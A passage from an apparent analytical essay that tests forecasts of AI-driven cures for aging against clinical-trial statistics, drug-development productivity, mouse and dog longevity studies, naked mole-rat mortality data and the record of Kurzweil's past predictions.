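Amodei has a good reply, which is that most drugs barely work and that stronger ones would need smaller trials. In a trial with two groups of equal size, let *h* be the treated group's risk of some event, such as a fracture or death, divided by the untreated group's risk. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need to observe about

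42 / (ln *h*)²

events.

| Reduction in risk | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,790 |
| 20% | 840 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 90% | 8 |

To detect its effect, a trial of a drug that halves the risk of a fracture therefore needs about a tenth as many fractures as a trial of one that cuts the risk by a fifth. It can have far fewer patients or finish much sooner. But the trial will still take years if the drug is slow to work, or if a regulator wants to know the effects of long-term use.

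Amodei's other reply is that AI could develop many drugs at once. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of working and needs seven years of trials. Testing them one after another would take an average of 70 years to find one that works. Testing 22 at once would give a 90% chance of finding one within seven years. Patients would probably get a working drug decades sooner, even though each drug's trials would still take seven years.

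The calculation assumes that the 22 candidates fail for unrelated reasons. If they all act on the same target and it is the wrong one, they all fail. Researchers then have to use what they learned to choose another target and run another seven-year trial. Running ten times as many trials can produce ten times as many treatments a year, but the second round can't start any sooner. Amodei's decade has room for one round of seven-year trials or up to ten rounds of one-year trials.

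Parallel trials also cost money. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on testing drugs in people, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Running ten times as many trials at the present price would cost $1.4 trillion a year and require ten times as many willing patients.

### The vaccine that took two days

Both sides cite the COVID-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on March 16, the final trial began on July 27, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. A more intelligent designer could have saved at most two days of the roughly eleven months between the genome's publication and the authorization.

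Proponents point out that eleven months is much less than ten years. Amodei argues that even this was too slow and that two months would have been enough. The vaccine does show how quickly a trial can go when the effect is large. Of about 30,000 volunteers, 185 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID, compared with 11 in the vaccinated group, which is far more evidence than the formula requires.

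However, the circumstances were unusually favorable. So many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results within months. Governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies started later trial phases before finishing earlier ones. The two-day design was also based on years of research into messenger RNA and related coronaviruses.

Most of the remaining delay came from checking safety. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose. If about 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than 1 in 5,000. The vaccine can cause a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which doctors discovered only after millions of people had received it. Enrolling more volunteers would reveal rare side effects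 sooner, but not those that take years to develop. Delayed side effects matter more for a drug against aging, which healthy people might take for decades.

### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

The strongest historical evidence against the idea that medical research lacks intelligence is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward), which Jack Scannell and his colleagues named in 2012. The number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing, for instance, got cheaper even faster than computer chips.

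Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* pokes fun at Kurzweil by extending the curve of drug development costs to 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the whole world produces. The projection isn't credible, but the trend behind it shows that medicine can get exponentially worse on some measures for sixty years.

Scannell gives two main explanations. First, old drugs remain good and become cheap after their patents expire. A new blood pressure pill must therefore be better than excellent, cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where nobody has had much success. Second, researchers have no good laboratory model of these diseases, meaning an animal, a dish of cells or a computer program that predicts what will happen in patients.

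*When Quality Beats Quantity*, an earlier paper of his, argues that small improvements in such models matter a great deal. As a simplified example, suppose the true quality of drug candidates and their scores in a laboratory model both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. If researchers test 100 candidates and pick the one with the highest score, its true quality will on average be 0.50 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 10,000 candidates would raise that to 0.77, but so would testing only 100 with a model whose correlation is 0.31.

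This is encouraging for Amodei, because a brilliant researcher might invent a better model of a disease. But Scannell expects AI to help only modestly in the near term. AI has made the most progress in chemistry, which is rarely what holds a drug back, and the data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train it well. Companies also have little reason to pay for better disease models, because once a trial has shown that a target works, competitors can use the result for free.

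AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of what AI has done for biology. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle because it worked much better than decades of careful physical modeling. But DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, the version biologists widely adopted, only in 2021. A drug project begun that year would normally end between 2031 and 2036, so no one can yet measure AlphaFold's effect on approvals. Scannell notes that computer scientists and molecular biologists have worked together on protein shapes for seventy years, which includes the whole period of Eroom's law.

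The decline did stop around 2010. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2024* reports that it approved 50 in 2024, equal to the average for 2018 to 2023. The research company Charles River counts 46 in 2025. Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall. Many of the new drugs treat rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Researchers can build good laboratory models of these diseases, but each drug helps fewer people. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* finds that the average cost of bringing a drug to market still rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

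The industry has also tried working on more drugs at once. The number in development roughly quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). Approvals only about doubled over the same period. The comparison is rough because the count includes approved drugs that companies are testing for new uses. Still, it suggests that ten times as many candidates would produce less than ten times as many treatments unless the candidates were also better.

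### AI-designed drugs in trials

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug.

AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1. A 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% passed, compared with about 70% of all drugs. Only 40% passed phase 2, which was no better than usual, according to the analysis. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported in November 2026 that 45% of the drugs from AI-based companies advanced from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. The 40% and 45% figures both come from small samples. If four out of ten drugs succeed, for example,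 the true success rate could be anywhere between 12% and 74%.

If the best of these figures hold up, success rates would rise from 70% to 85% in phase 1 and from 29% to 45% in phase 2. Together, these gains would produce 1.9 times as many approvals from the same number of candidates. Few inventions in the industry's history have done as much. The increase would still be far from tenfold, and it would not speed up the development of each drug.

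Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best test so far because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Singh reports that the company went from target to candidate in 18 months, instead of the usual three to four years. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, higher doses brought larger improvements in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so part of that difference could easily be chance.

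A phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics in China. Each patient will be treated for 52 weeks, but the trial should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial will therefore last over two years longer than one patient's treatment, chiefly because of the time needed to recruit patients. AI saved up to two and a half years at the start of the project, which is less time than this one trial will take.

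Some of this delay is avoidable. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. Changing the rules elsewhere would require political agreement, which is hard to get even for good ideas.

Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate in patients, mainly because too few had finished late-stage trials. In *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, Mark Gerstein of Yale admits that AI has discovered fewer drugs than researchers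 had hoped.

A computer model that could predict how patients respond would remove much of the need for trials. The chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that good models exist for atoms and proteins, but not for people. Several companies are trying to build models of people. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its predictions for six large trials before the results were known, and KSL reports that five were right. Coin flips would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but far from proof. Such predictions could already help companies decide which trials to run. No regulator would accept them in place of trials without a much longer record, and building that record requires checking predictions against real trials.

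Hassabis's forecast of ten years therefore looks too short for most diseases. With trials as they are now, even perfect drugs for every disease, designed tomorrow, would take most of the decade to reach patients. For his forecast to hold, trials would have to become much shorter very soon, and the first or second attempt at nearly every disease would have to work.

### Why aging is harder to test

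Amodei's argument that strong drugs need only short trials is weakest for aging. Unless a treatment reverses aging, its effect on deaths builds up so slowly that even a powerful drug would look weak for many years.

Researchers can sometimes study a drug's effects in people who already take it. Adevărul's *Un medicament pentru diabet scade riscul de deces* describes a study of 438 older women with diabetes, half of whom took metformin and half another type of diabetes drug. The researchers followed them for an average of 14 to 15 years to see who reached 90, and noted that no ordinary trial could follow people for that long. However, doctors had chosen each woman's drug, so the groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

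Long trials also discourage investors. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that compared blood cancers with solid tumors. The FDA usually approves blood cancer drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for longer survival, but it does so for only about half of solid tumor drugs. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The FDA has no accepted surrogate endpoint for aging.

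A reliable biomarker of aging could fill this gap. Many measurements change with age, so finding a candidate is easy. It is much harder to show that changing the measurement changes how long people live. Dyeing gray hair, for example, changes a sign of age without extending life.

The drug pelacarsen shows how a more respected marker can fail. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that is linked to heart disease. But in September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial (the same trial that BioinvestGPT got wrong). The best-known markers of aging are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Some studies have found that people on metformin look younger by these clocks, but SciTechDaily's *Could a Decades-Old Diabetes Drug Help the Body Age More Slowly?* warns that this doesn't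 show that they will stay healthy longer.

Amodei sees this danger and asks for biomarkers that are "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A powerful AI could make the problem worse, because if it searched millions of molecules for the one that most improved a clock, it might well find one that changed only the clock.

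To prove that a biomarker works, researchers need a treatment that extends life and a trial long enough to show it. They then check whether early changes in the marker predicted who benefited. The marker might still fail to predict the effects of a treatment that works differently. So a biomarker could speed up later trials, but not the first one. Bone density was already easy to measure, yet researchers needed 12 years to get it qualified as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could help with the data if their owners agreed to share them.

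Regulation is another difficulty, because the FDA approves drugs for particular conditions and does not treat aging as one of them. So even companies that hope to slow aging test their drugs against individual diseases. The agency has been more flexible about pets. In February 2025 its veterinary branch accepted that a drug from the company Loyal had a reasonable expectation of extending older dogs' lives, one step toward conditional approval.

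Nir Barzilai, whom TIME's *An Antiaging Medicine Could Already Exist* (2026) profiles as a leading promoter of using existing drugs against aging, helped design a trial to get around this. The trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), would give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes, at 14 American research institutions, for about six years. Researchers would record how long people go before they die or develop one of several diseases of old age, such as heart disease, cancer or dementia, so they would not have to wait for enough deaths. If metformin delayed the whole group of diseases, it would probably be acting on something they have in common. FDA officials were receptive to the design when Barzilai and his colleagues presented it in 2015.

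Combining the diseases makes the trial feasible. If 5% of participants a year died or developed one of them, there would be about 800 such events in six years, enough to detect a reduction in risk of about 20%. Only about 390 participants would die in that time, by the Gompertz rates used earlier, so a trial that counted only deaths could detect only a reduction of 28% or more. Even if metformin cut the risk of death by 20% at every age, it would add about two and a half years to the average life, which is modest by the standards of this debate.

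The organizers of the TAME trial have been seeking funding for more than ten years. Metformin is cheap and off-patent, so no company could expect to earn back the cost of the trial. In September 2026, Khaberni's *مفاجأة علمية.. دواء سكري شائع قد يصبح علاجا لإبطاء الشيخوخة* still described the trial in the future tense. Researchers must still identify the right people to treat and the right outcomes to measure, according to a review published a month earlier and quoted in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026). If the trial enrolled its first patients in 2027, it would not finish before 2033, a year after Kurzweil expects escape velocity.

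## Can aging be slowed or reversed in animals and in people?

Trials such as TAME would test whether an effect already found in mice also occurs in people. Several drugs make mice live longer, although metformin on its own did not extend their lives in the most careful tests. The evidence weakens with each step from mice toward people. In *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) acknowledge that nobody has proved that any treatment slows human aging. All three work on such treatments, and Austad is the biologist who bet that someone already alive will reach 150.

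### Drugs in mice

Many claims of longer-lived mice each come from one laboratory that used a single inbred strain, or that compared treated mice with untreated ones that died unusually young. The US National Institute on Aging supports the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which began in 2004 to test drugs more reliably. The ITP tests each drug on genetically diverse mice of both sexes at three sites, in Maine, Michigan and Texas. It uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and it publishes its results even when a drug doesn't work.

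Fourteen drugs or combinations have passed in at least one sex. The best single drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to stop transplant patients from rejecting a new organ. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that drives growth when food is plentiful. Rapamycin raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. According to *Longevity, aging and rapamycin*, the lowest of three doses lengthened life only in females, while the two higher ones worked in both sexes. Females have more of the drug in their blood after eating the same food, which may be why their lifespan increases more.

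Nine of the 14 worked only in males at the doses tested, and nobody knows why. *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*, an ITP paper from 2025, found the same pattern in three drugs. When started at 16 months, the same dose of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of males but shortened those of females. Old females had about three times as much of it in their blood as old males, so it may have poisoned them.

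Experts proposed every drug on the testing program's list, yet only about 15% of the drugs it accepts lengthen life at the first dose tried. Austad and colleagues see no evidence that language models would choose better. They are more hopeful about a computer model trained on chemicals in the blood of mice. Its developers took five life-extending treatments, trained the model on four at a time, and tested it on males given the fifth. It correctly predicted longer lives for all five treatments, but its developers have not yet shown that it can identify drugs that don't lengthen life.

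The biggest surprise was that rapamycin still worked when treatment started late in life. According to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, most researchers expected little from a drug given to old animals. But starting rapamycin at about 20 months lengthened life roughly as much as starting it at nine months. In *Rapamycin-mediated mouse lifespan extension*, males that took a high dose for only three months, starting at 20 months, gained about as much median lifespan as males that took it for the rest of their lives (9% to 11%). If the risk of death depended only on damage already done, a drug that does not repair damage should have come too late. These results fit, but don't prove, Blagosklonny's view that growth processes that never switch off cause much of the harm.

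Rapamycin does more than prevent tumors in these mice, about 80% of which die of cancer. When researchers examined treated mice at 22 months, before most of them would have died, nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue change were less common, five of them by a statistically significant margin. The changes were in organs that included the heart, liver and tendons. Still, any part of the gain that does come from preventing cancer will carry over poorly to people, because cancer causes a much smaller share of human deaths.

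### Combinations and reprogramming

If aging has several causes, two drugs should do better than one. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2022) tested rapamycin together with acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch. Untreated mice at the Texas site died unusually young that year, which made the treated mice look better by comparison, so the researchers repeated the analysis without Texas.

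| Mice and age at first dose | Rise in median lifespan, all sites | Without Texas | Rise in 90th percentile, all sites | Without Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females, 9 months | 28% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| Males, 9 months | 37% | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| Females, 16 months | 12% | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Males, 16 months | 14% | 0% | 18% | 17% |

Males on both drugs lived longer than males given the same dose of rapamycin alone in earlier years, but females did not show this gain. Both sexes lost much of the benefit when treatment started at 16 months, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that rapamycin works just as well when mice start it late. Strong and colleagues suspected that males got too little of the drug but had not tested this.

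Amodei wrote that drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The ITP measures maximum lifespan at the 90th percentile, because the age of the single oldest animal depends heavily on luck and group size. By that measure, the combination with the largest effect on median lifespan produced an increase of 18% to 24%. These results are from mice, so they don't refute his claim about rats, but they give it little support.

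In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne reported that rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%, more than either did alone. In 2023 de Grey's LEV Foundation began giving about 1,000 middle-aged mice up to four treatments: rapamycin, a drug to kill worn-out cells, transplants of young blood stem cells, and a gene therapy that lengthens telomeres. The study has not tripled the mice's remaining lifespan, which was de Grey's milestone.

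Partial reprogramming is a newer idea and comes closer to reversing aging. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. An animal whose cells all did this would die or develop tumors. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on some of these genes only briefly, and a cell can regain some features of youth while remaining a skin or nerve cell. Rejuvenate Bio, a company in San Diego, used a virus to put three of the genes into mice that were 124 weeks old. Treated mice lived a median of about 18 more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice.

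Doubling the remaining life of animals that old is extraordinary, but it lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%, less than rapamycin does. The study was also small, and it needs the sort of three-site repetition that many earlier results have failed. The ITP could not reproduce other studies' findings that metformin, nicotinamide riboside (a popular supplement) and alpha-ketoglutarate lengthen the lives of mice.

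Some of the largest and most reliable gains in mouse lifespan come from genetic mutations rather than drugs. A single mutation that prevents Ames dwarf mice from making growth hormone lengthens their lives by more than 40%. But six weeks of growth hormone injections early in life cancel the whole benefit. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on what happens before puberty, which is discouraging for adults. People with Laron syndrome, whose bodies cannot respond to growth hormone, rarely get cancer or diabetes, but nobody has shown that they live unusually long.

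### Why the gains may shrink

In the ITP's more cautious analysis, rapamycin and acarbose extended the lives of female mice by 199 days. Any equivalent gain in people would depend on what one assumes carries over from mice.

If people gained the same number of days as the mice, they would live about half a year longer. If they gained the same proportion, 22%, a life of 80 years would become one of nearly 98. The drugs might instead cut people's risk of death by the same factor as in mice. In laboratory mice, that risk doubles about every 0.27 years (Zhang and Gems, 2026, *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*). The 199 days gained therefore equal about two doublings, so the treated mice had roughly a quarter of the usual risk at each age. The same reduction in risk would give people 16 more years.

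De Grey argues that drugs that imitate the effects of eating less can add only about as many months to a human life as to a mouse's. In a famine, an animal does well to postpone breeding and stay in good condition until food returns. Famines depend on the weather, so they last no longer for long-lived animals than for short-lived ones. To survive an extra year, a mouse has to slow its aging a great deal, but an animal that lives for decades has to slow it only slightly. Natural selection would therefore have given each species about the same number of extra months, and a drug that triggers the same response can't add more than that.

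The argument is plausible, and it counts against researchers' promises that people could live 20% longer. It applies only to treatments that work through the famine response. Rapamycin may partly work this way, since it inhibits mTOR, which responds to nutrients. The argument doesn't apply to repairing damage, as de Grey proposes, but that approach also hasn't produced a large result in mice that could be extrapolated to people.

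### Monkeys and dogs

Eating less has the longest record of any treatment in rodents, where cutting food by about 30% lengthens life in both sexes and in many strains. Between 1987 and 2017, researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the National Institute on Aging tested it on rhesus monkeys in separate studies. The monkeys on restricted diets lived significantly longer in the Wisconsin study but not in the institute's, though both studies found some health benefits.

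The most likely explanation is the comparison monkeys' diet. These monkeys were heavier in Wisconsin than at the institute, where they were already fairly lean, so the restricted diet in Wisconsin may mostly have prevented excess weight. The two research groups also used different foods, treated illnesses differently, and had to decide how to handle endometriosis, which kills many captive females that never breed. Three decades of work therefore produced no clear answer, and a drug trial in people could end the same way.

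We know little about how eating very little affects people. Volunteers who have kept to severe diets for years are much healthier than sedentary, overweight people, but they have few obvious advantages over people who are equally lean for other reasons. Participants in a two-year controlled trial could not cut their food nearly as much as researchers cut it for laboratory animals, but even modest cuts improved their heart and metabolic health. The trial excluded anyone who already exercised as much as the US government recommends, so it doesn't show what fit people would gain.

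Tests of rapamycin in marmosets, which are small monkeys, have so far been short and found no serious side effects. Research is further along in dogs, which share our homes, get many of our diseases and age several times faster than we do. Two trials, of ten weeks and six months, found rapamycin safe in pet dogs, and the shorter one also found signs of better heart function. A larger trial called TRIAD, still running in September 2026, is comparing rapamycin with a placebo, with lifespan as the main outcome. It has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan, or about 13 months for a dog that would otherwise have lived 12 years. It should be the first good test of whether the drug that works best in mice also works in a larger animal living outside a laboratory.

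The company Loyal is seeking conditional approval for a pill for older dogs, which would let it sell the pill while it gathers proof that it works. Another Loyal product is for large breeds, which age faster than small ones. It lowers IGF-1, a growth signal that is also low in dwarf mice.

### Trials in people

Trials in people have been small or short, and few have measured anything close to survival. In 2014 researchers reported that older volunteers who took everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, responded about 20% better to a flu vaccine, which suggested a younger immune system. But in a late-stage trial in 2019, another drug that acts on mTOR failed to protect older people from respiratory illness. In a trial called PEARL, healthy adults took low weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, the outcome the researchers had chosen in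 advance. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain, but when a trial measures many outcomes, a few will usually improve by chance.

None of this shows that rapamycin fails to slow human aging, since 48 weeks is a very short part of a human life. Austad and colleagues report that demand for the drug is already growing, both through doctors willing to prescribe it for an unapproved purpose and through sellers who don't ask for a prescription.

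Senolytics, drugs that kill worn-out (senescent) cells, have had less success. Removing these cells is one of the seven repairs on de Grey's list. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology announced that its senolytic relieved pain in arthritic knees no better than a placebo. Fisetin, a plant compound that many people buy to kill worn-out cells, had no effect on lifespan in the ITP's mice. It also failed to remove these cells from any of the three tissues the researchers examined, so the result is stronger evidence against fisetin than against senolytics in general. Austad and colleagues doubt the approach itself. They point out that the term "senescent" covers several kinds of cell, and that the original work on cells that stop dividing in a dish may have little to do with how a body ages.

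In January 2026 the FDA allowed the Boston company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of reprogramming, in patients with glaucoma or a kind of stroke in the optic nerve. Doctors inject a virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches the genes on. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small, fairly isolated and easy to examine. A good result would show that old nerve cells in a living person can recover some function, but treating a whole body would be far harder and more dangerous.

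### Longer life and longer frailty

Extra years are worth much less if people spend them unable to get out of bed. Zhang and Gems looked for this problem in *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm that lives for a few weeks. They kept worms at different temperatures, with or without an antibiotic, and with or without mutations known to lengthen life. Every two or three days they prodded each worm with a platinum wire and counted it as decrepit once it could no longer crawl away in smooth waves.

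The worms lived longer in 44 of 46 comparisons. Demographers usually take a slower rise in the risk of death with age as a sign of slower aging. But 21 of the 27 treatments that slowed this rise also increased the share of their lives that worms spent decrepit. The worms that lived longest accounted for most of the extra decrepitude. They stayed alive in poor condition, and their late deaths made the risk seem to rise more slowly.

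In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the worms also had more healthy days. But in 30 of those 36, their risk of death was lower from the beginning of adulthood, and the risk rose more slowly in only 16. Counting only deaths in a human trial could therefore make prolonged frailty look like slower aging.

Suppose someone who would have had 70 healthy years and 10 frail ones lives to 120 instead. They would be frail for 15 years if the proportions stayed the same, or 30 if the frail share doubled.

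Austad and colleagues reply that they know of no mammal in which a treatment lengthened life without also lengthening health. Long-lived mice keep a fairly youthful heart, grip and sense of balance at ages when ordinary mice are failing. This is the best reason to hope that worms are a poor guide, especially since bacteria in the worms' food infect and kill many of them. But Austad and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the mouse evidence. Regulations require laboratories to kill animals that are visibly suffering, so no mouse can live through a long period of decrepitude.

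Ordinary medicine has already added both healthy and unhealthy years to human life. Between 1990 and 2016, life expectancy rose by 4.5 years for American men and 2.4 years for American women. About a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's was time in poor health.

### The animal whose risk does not rise

Proponents can point to the naked mole-rat, a mouse-sized African rodent that seems to escape the Gompertz law. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2018), in *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, analyzed records of 3,299 captive animals, 447 of which had died. After the first months of adulthood, the risk of death stayed below 1 in 10,000 per day and was no higher in old animals than in young ones. The researchers, who worked for Calico, a company Google founded to study aging, called the species "a non-aging mammal".

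Beltrán-Sánchez and Finch (2018) thought the claim went too far. In *Age is just a number*, they argued that a sample of 3,299 animals cannot reveal a daily risk smaller than 1 in 3,299. This seems mistaken, because the original researchers divided the number of deaths by the total days of observation across all the animals, which run into the millions.

Dammann, Scherag and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, made two better objections. First, very few of the animals were old. In most mammals the risk of death starts to climb in the second half of the maximum lifespan, which for naked mole-rats would mean after about 17 years. The original researchers had followed only 23 animals to the age of 18. Second, the records contained no deaths between 1978 and January 2008, because the study included only animals that were still alive at that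 point or were born later. To show the effect of such an omission, Dammann and colleagues deleted the early deaths from their own records of a related mole-rat, and its median survival rose from 8.0 years to 10.8.

Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein answered the second objection well. In *Response to comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'* (2019), they dropped the disputed years and got the same result. In *Five years later, with double the demographic data* (2024), they had data on 6,893 animals and 755 deaths, and the new years analyzed separately again showed no rise in mortality with age. Very old animals are still scarce. When the oldest animal with a recorded death died, at almost 31, only ten others of that age were left under observation. The animals also all come from one collection, and no other is large enough for an independent check.

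Naked mole-rats' risk of death seems to stay flat for at least the first two decades of life, but the evidence is less certain after that. They still change with age, since researchers can use an epigenetic clock to distinguish old animals from young ones, and a few of the oldest have lost muscle. Their risk of death isn't especially low. In 2018, Ruby and colleagues estimated the overall risk at 8 in 100,000 per day, or about 3% a year. A person in their mid-seventies faces the same risk, but naked mole-rats live long because theirs stays at that level.

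The naked mole-rat shows that a mammal can live for decades without becoming more likely to die, but not that anyone can give this property to a mammal that lacks it. The Damaraland mole-rat, a relative with a similar way of life, does age, and comparing the two might reveal what makes the difference. But the two species have had about 26 million years to diverge, and the difference may involve thousands of genes.

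Humans may also have less left to gain than mice. Ruby and colleagues use a formula that predicts a mammal's maximum lifespan from its weight. It predicts 8.4 years for a naked mole-rat, but the oldest has lived to 40, nearly five times as long. For a 70-kilogram person it predicts 27 years, and Jeanne Calment lived to 122, about four and a half times as long. Mice live only about half as long as the formula predicts. If long-lived species evolved their long lives through better bodily defenses, humans already have many of the improvements that a drug might give a mouse.

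### The largest effects so far

For people who are already middle-aged, the most relevant animal studies are those that start treatment in middle age. In the ITP's first rapamycin study, published in 2009, treatment starting at 600 days increased the remaining lifespan of female mice by 38% and of males by 28%. The combination of rapamycin and acarbose increased males' remaining lifespan by about 46% when started at nine months, but a nine-month-old mouse is still a fairly young adult. De Grey's milestone requires a 200% increase. If the 38% increase carried over fully to people, a 50-year-old with 30 years left would gain about 11 years.

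No drug has yet lengthened the lives of healthy people in a trial. Perhaps the most encouraging result comes from empagliflozin, a diabetes drug of the same type as canagliflozin. In a trial published in 2015 of about 7,000 patients with diabetes and heart disease, those who took it were 32% less likely to die over roughly three years. A drug that cut everyone's risk of death by that much at every age would add about four and a half years to the average life. Healthy people would probably gain less, because the patients in the trial had failing hearts and blood vessels for the drug to protect. For comparison, smokers who quit at 50 gain about six years.

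## How such forecasts have fared, and whether they follow the forecaster's wishes

Many forecasts of intelligent machines and an end to aging have already passed their dates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1962 I. J. Good thought that a computer able to design better computers would probably exist by 1978. He expected it to cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, according to the science writer Adam Becker (2025) in his book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay. Such failures are easy to collect, but skeptics have also made many failed predictions.

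### Kurzweil's predictions

In 1999 Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 147 predictions for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and put his accuracy at 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for the same year. According to the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the volunteers judged slightly less than a third true, about a third false, and the rest somewhere in between.

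The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 12% of them true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about 10%. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people might think the caller was in the room.

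Part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from how generously one reads his predictions. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and defended this partly by counting each core of a modern chip as a separate computer. The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, which was wrong, and local roads that would still be mostly conventional, which was right because nothing had changed. The volunteers counted this as one failure and one success.

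Many of the predictions also depend on computers getting faster, so if that trend continues, many can come true together. It is hard to say whether getting a third right is good, because nobody knows how well other informed people would have done in 1999.

One participant in the discussion had the impression that Kurzweil's predictions about software did much better than those about hardware and biology. For example, speech recognition and translation apps arrived, though some only just in time. If that impression is right, it suggests taking his date for human-level AI more seriously than his date for the end of aging. He has also kept the AI date at 2029 since 1999, while his dates for aging have moved.

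### Proponents' dates for the end of aging

In March 2009, Kurzweil, then 61, told Rolling Stone that in 15 years he expected "to be biologically 40" (Kushner 2009, *When Humans & Machines Merge*). He also expected medicine to reach a tipping point in 15 years, after which it could keep people alive indefinitely. Both predictions were for 2024. Becker observes that the rejuvenation does not seem to have happened.

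In 2024 Kurzweil told an audience in Texas that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. By July 2026, according to Gefen, the date was about 2032. Kurzweil may have been quoting a different part of the same forecast, because he had also given a range of 2029 to 2035, and 2032 is its midpoint. The eight-year slip from 2024 to 2032 is harder to dismiss.

His plan for the 2030s also depends on nanotechnology, which is behind schedule. In 2005 he predicted that nanotechnology-based devices in the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Nobody has built such a device, and only three years of the decade remain. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on molecular machines, told Becker that trying to shrink the design of a car or a bicycle to that scale "just makes no sense". But Stoddart expected doctors to eventually use some kind of molecular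 machine.

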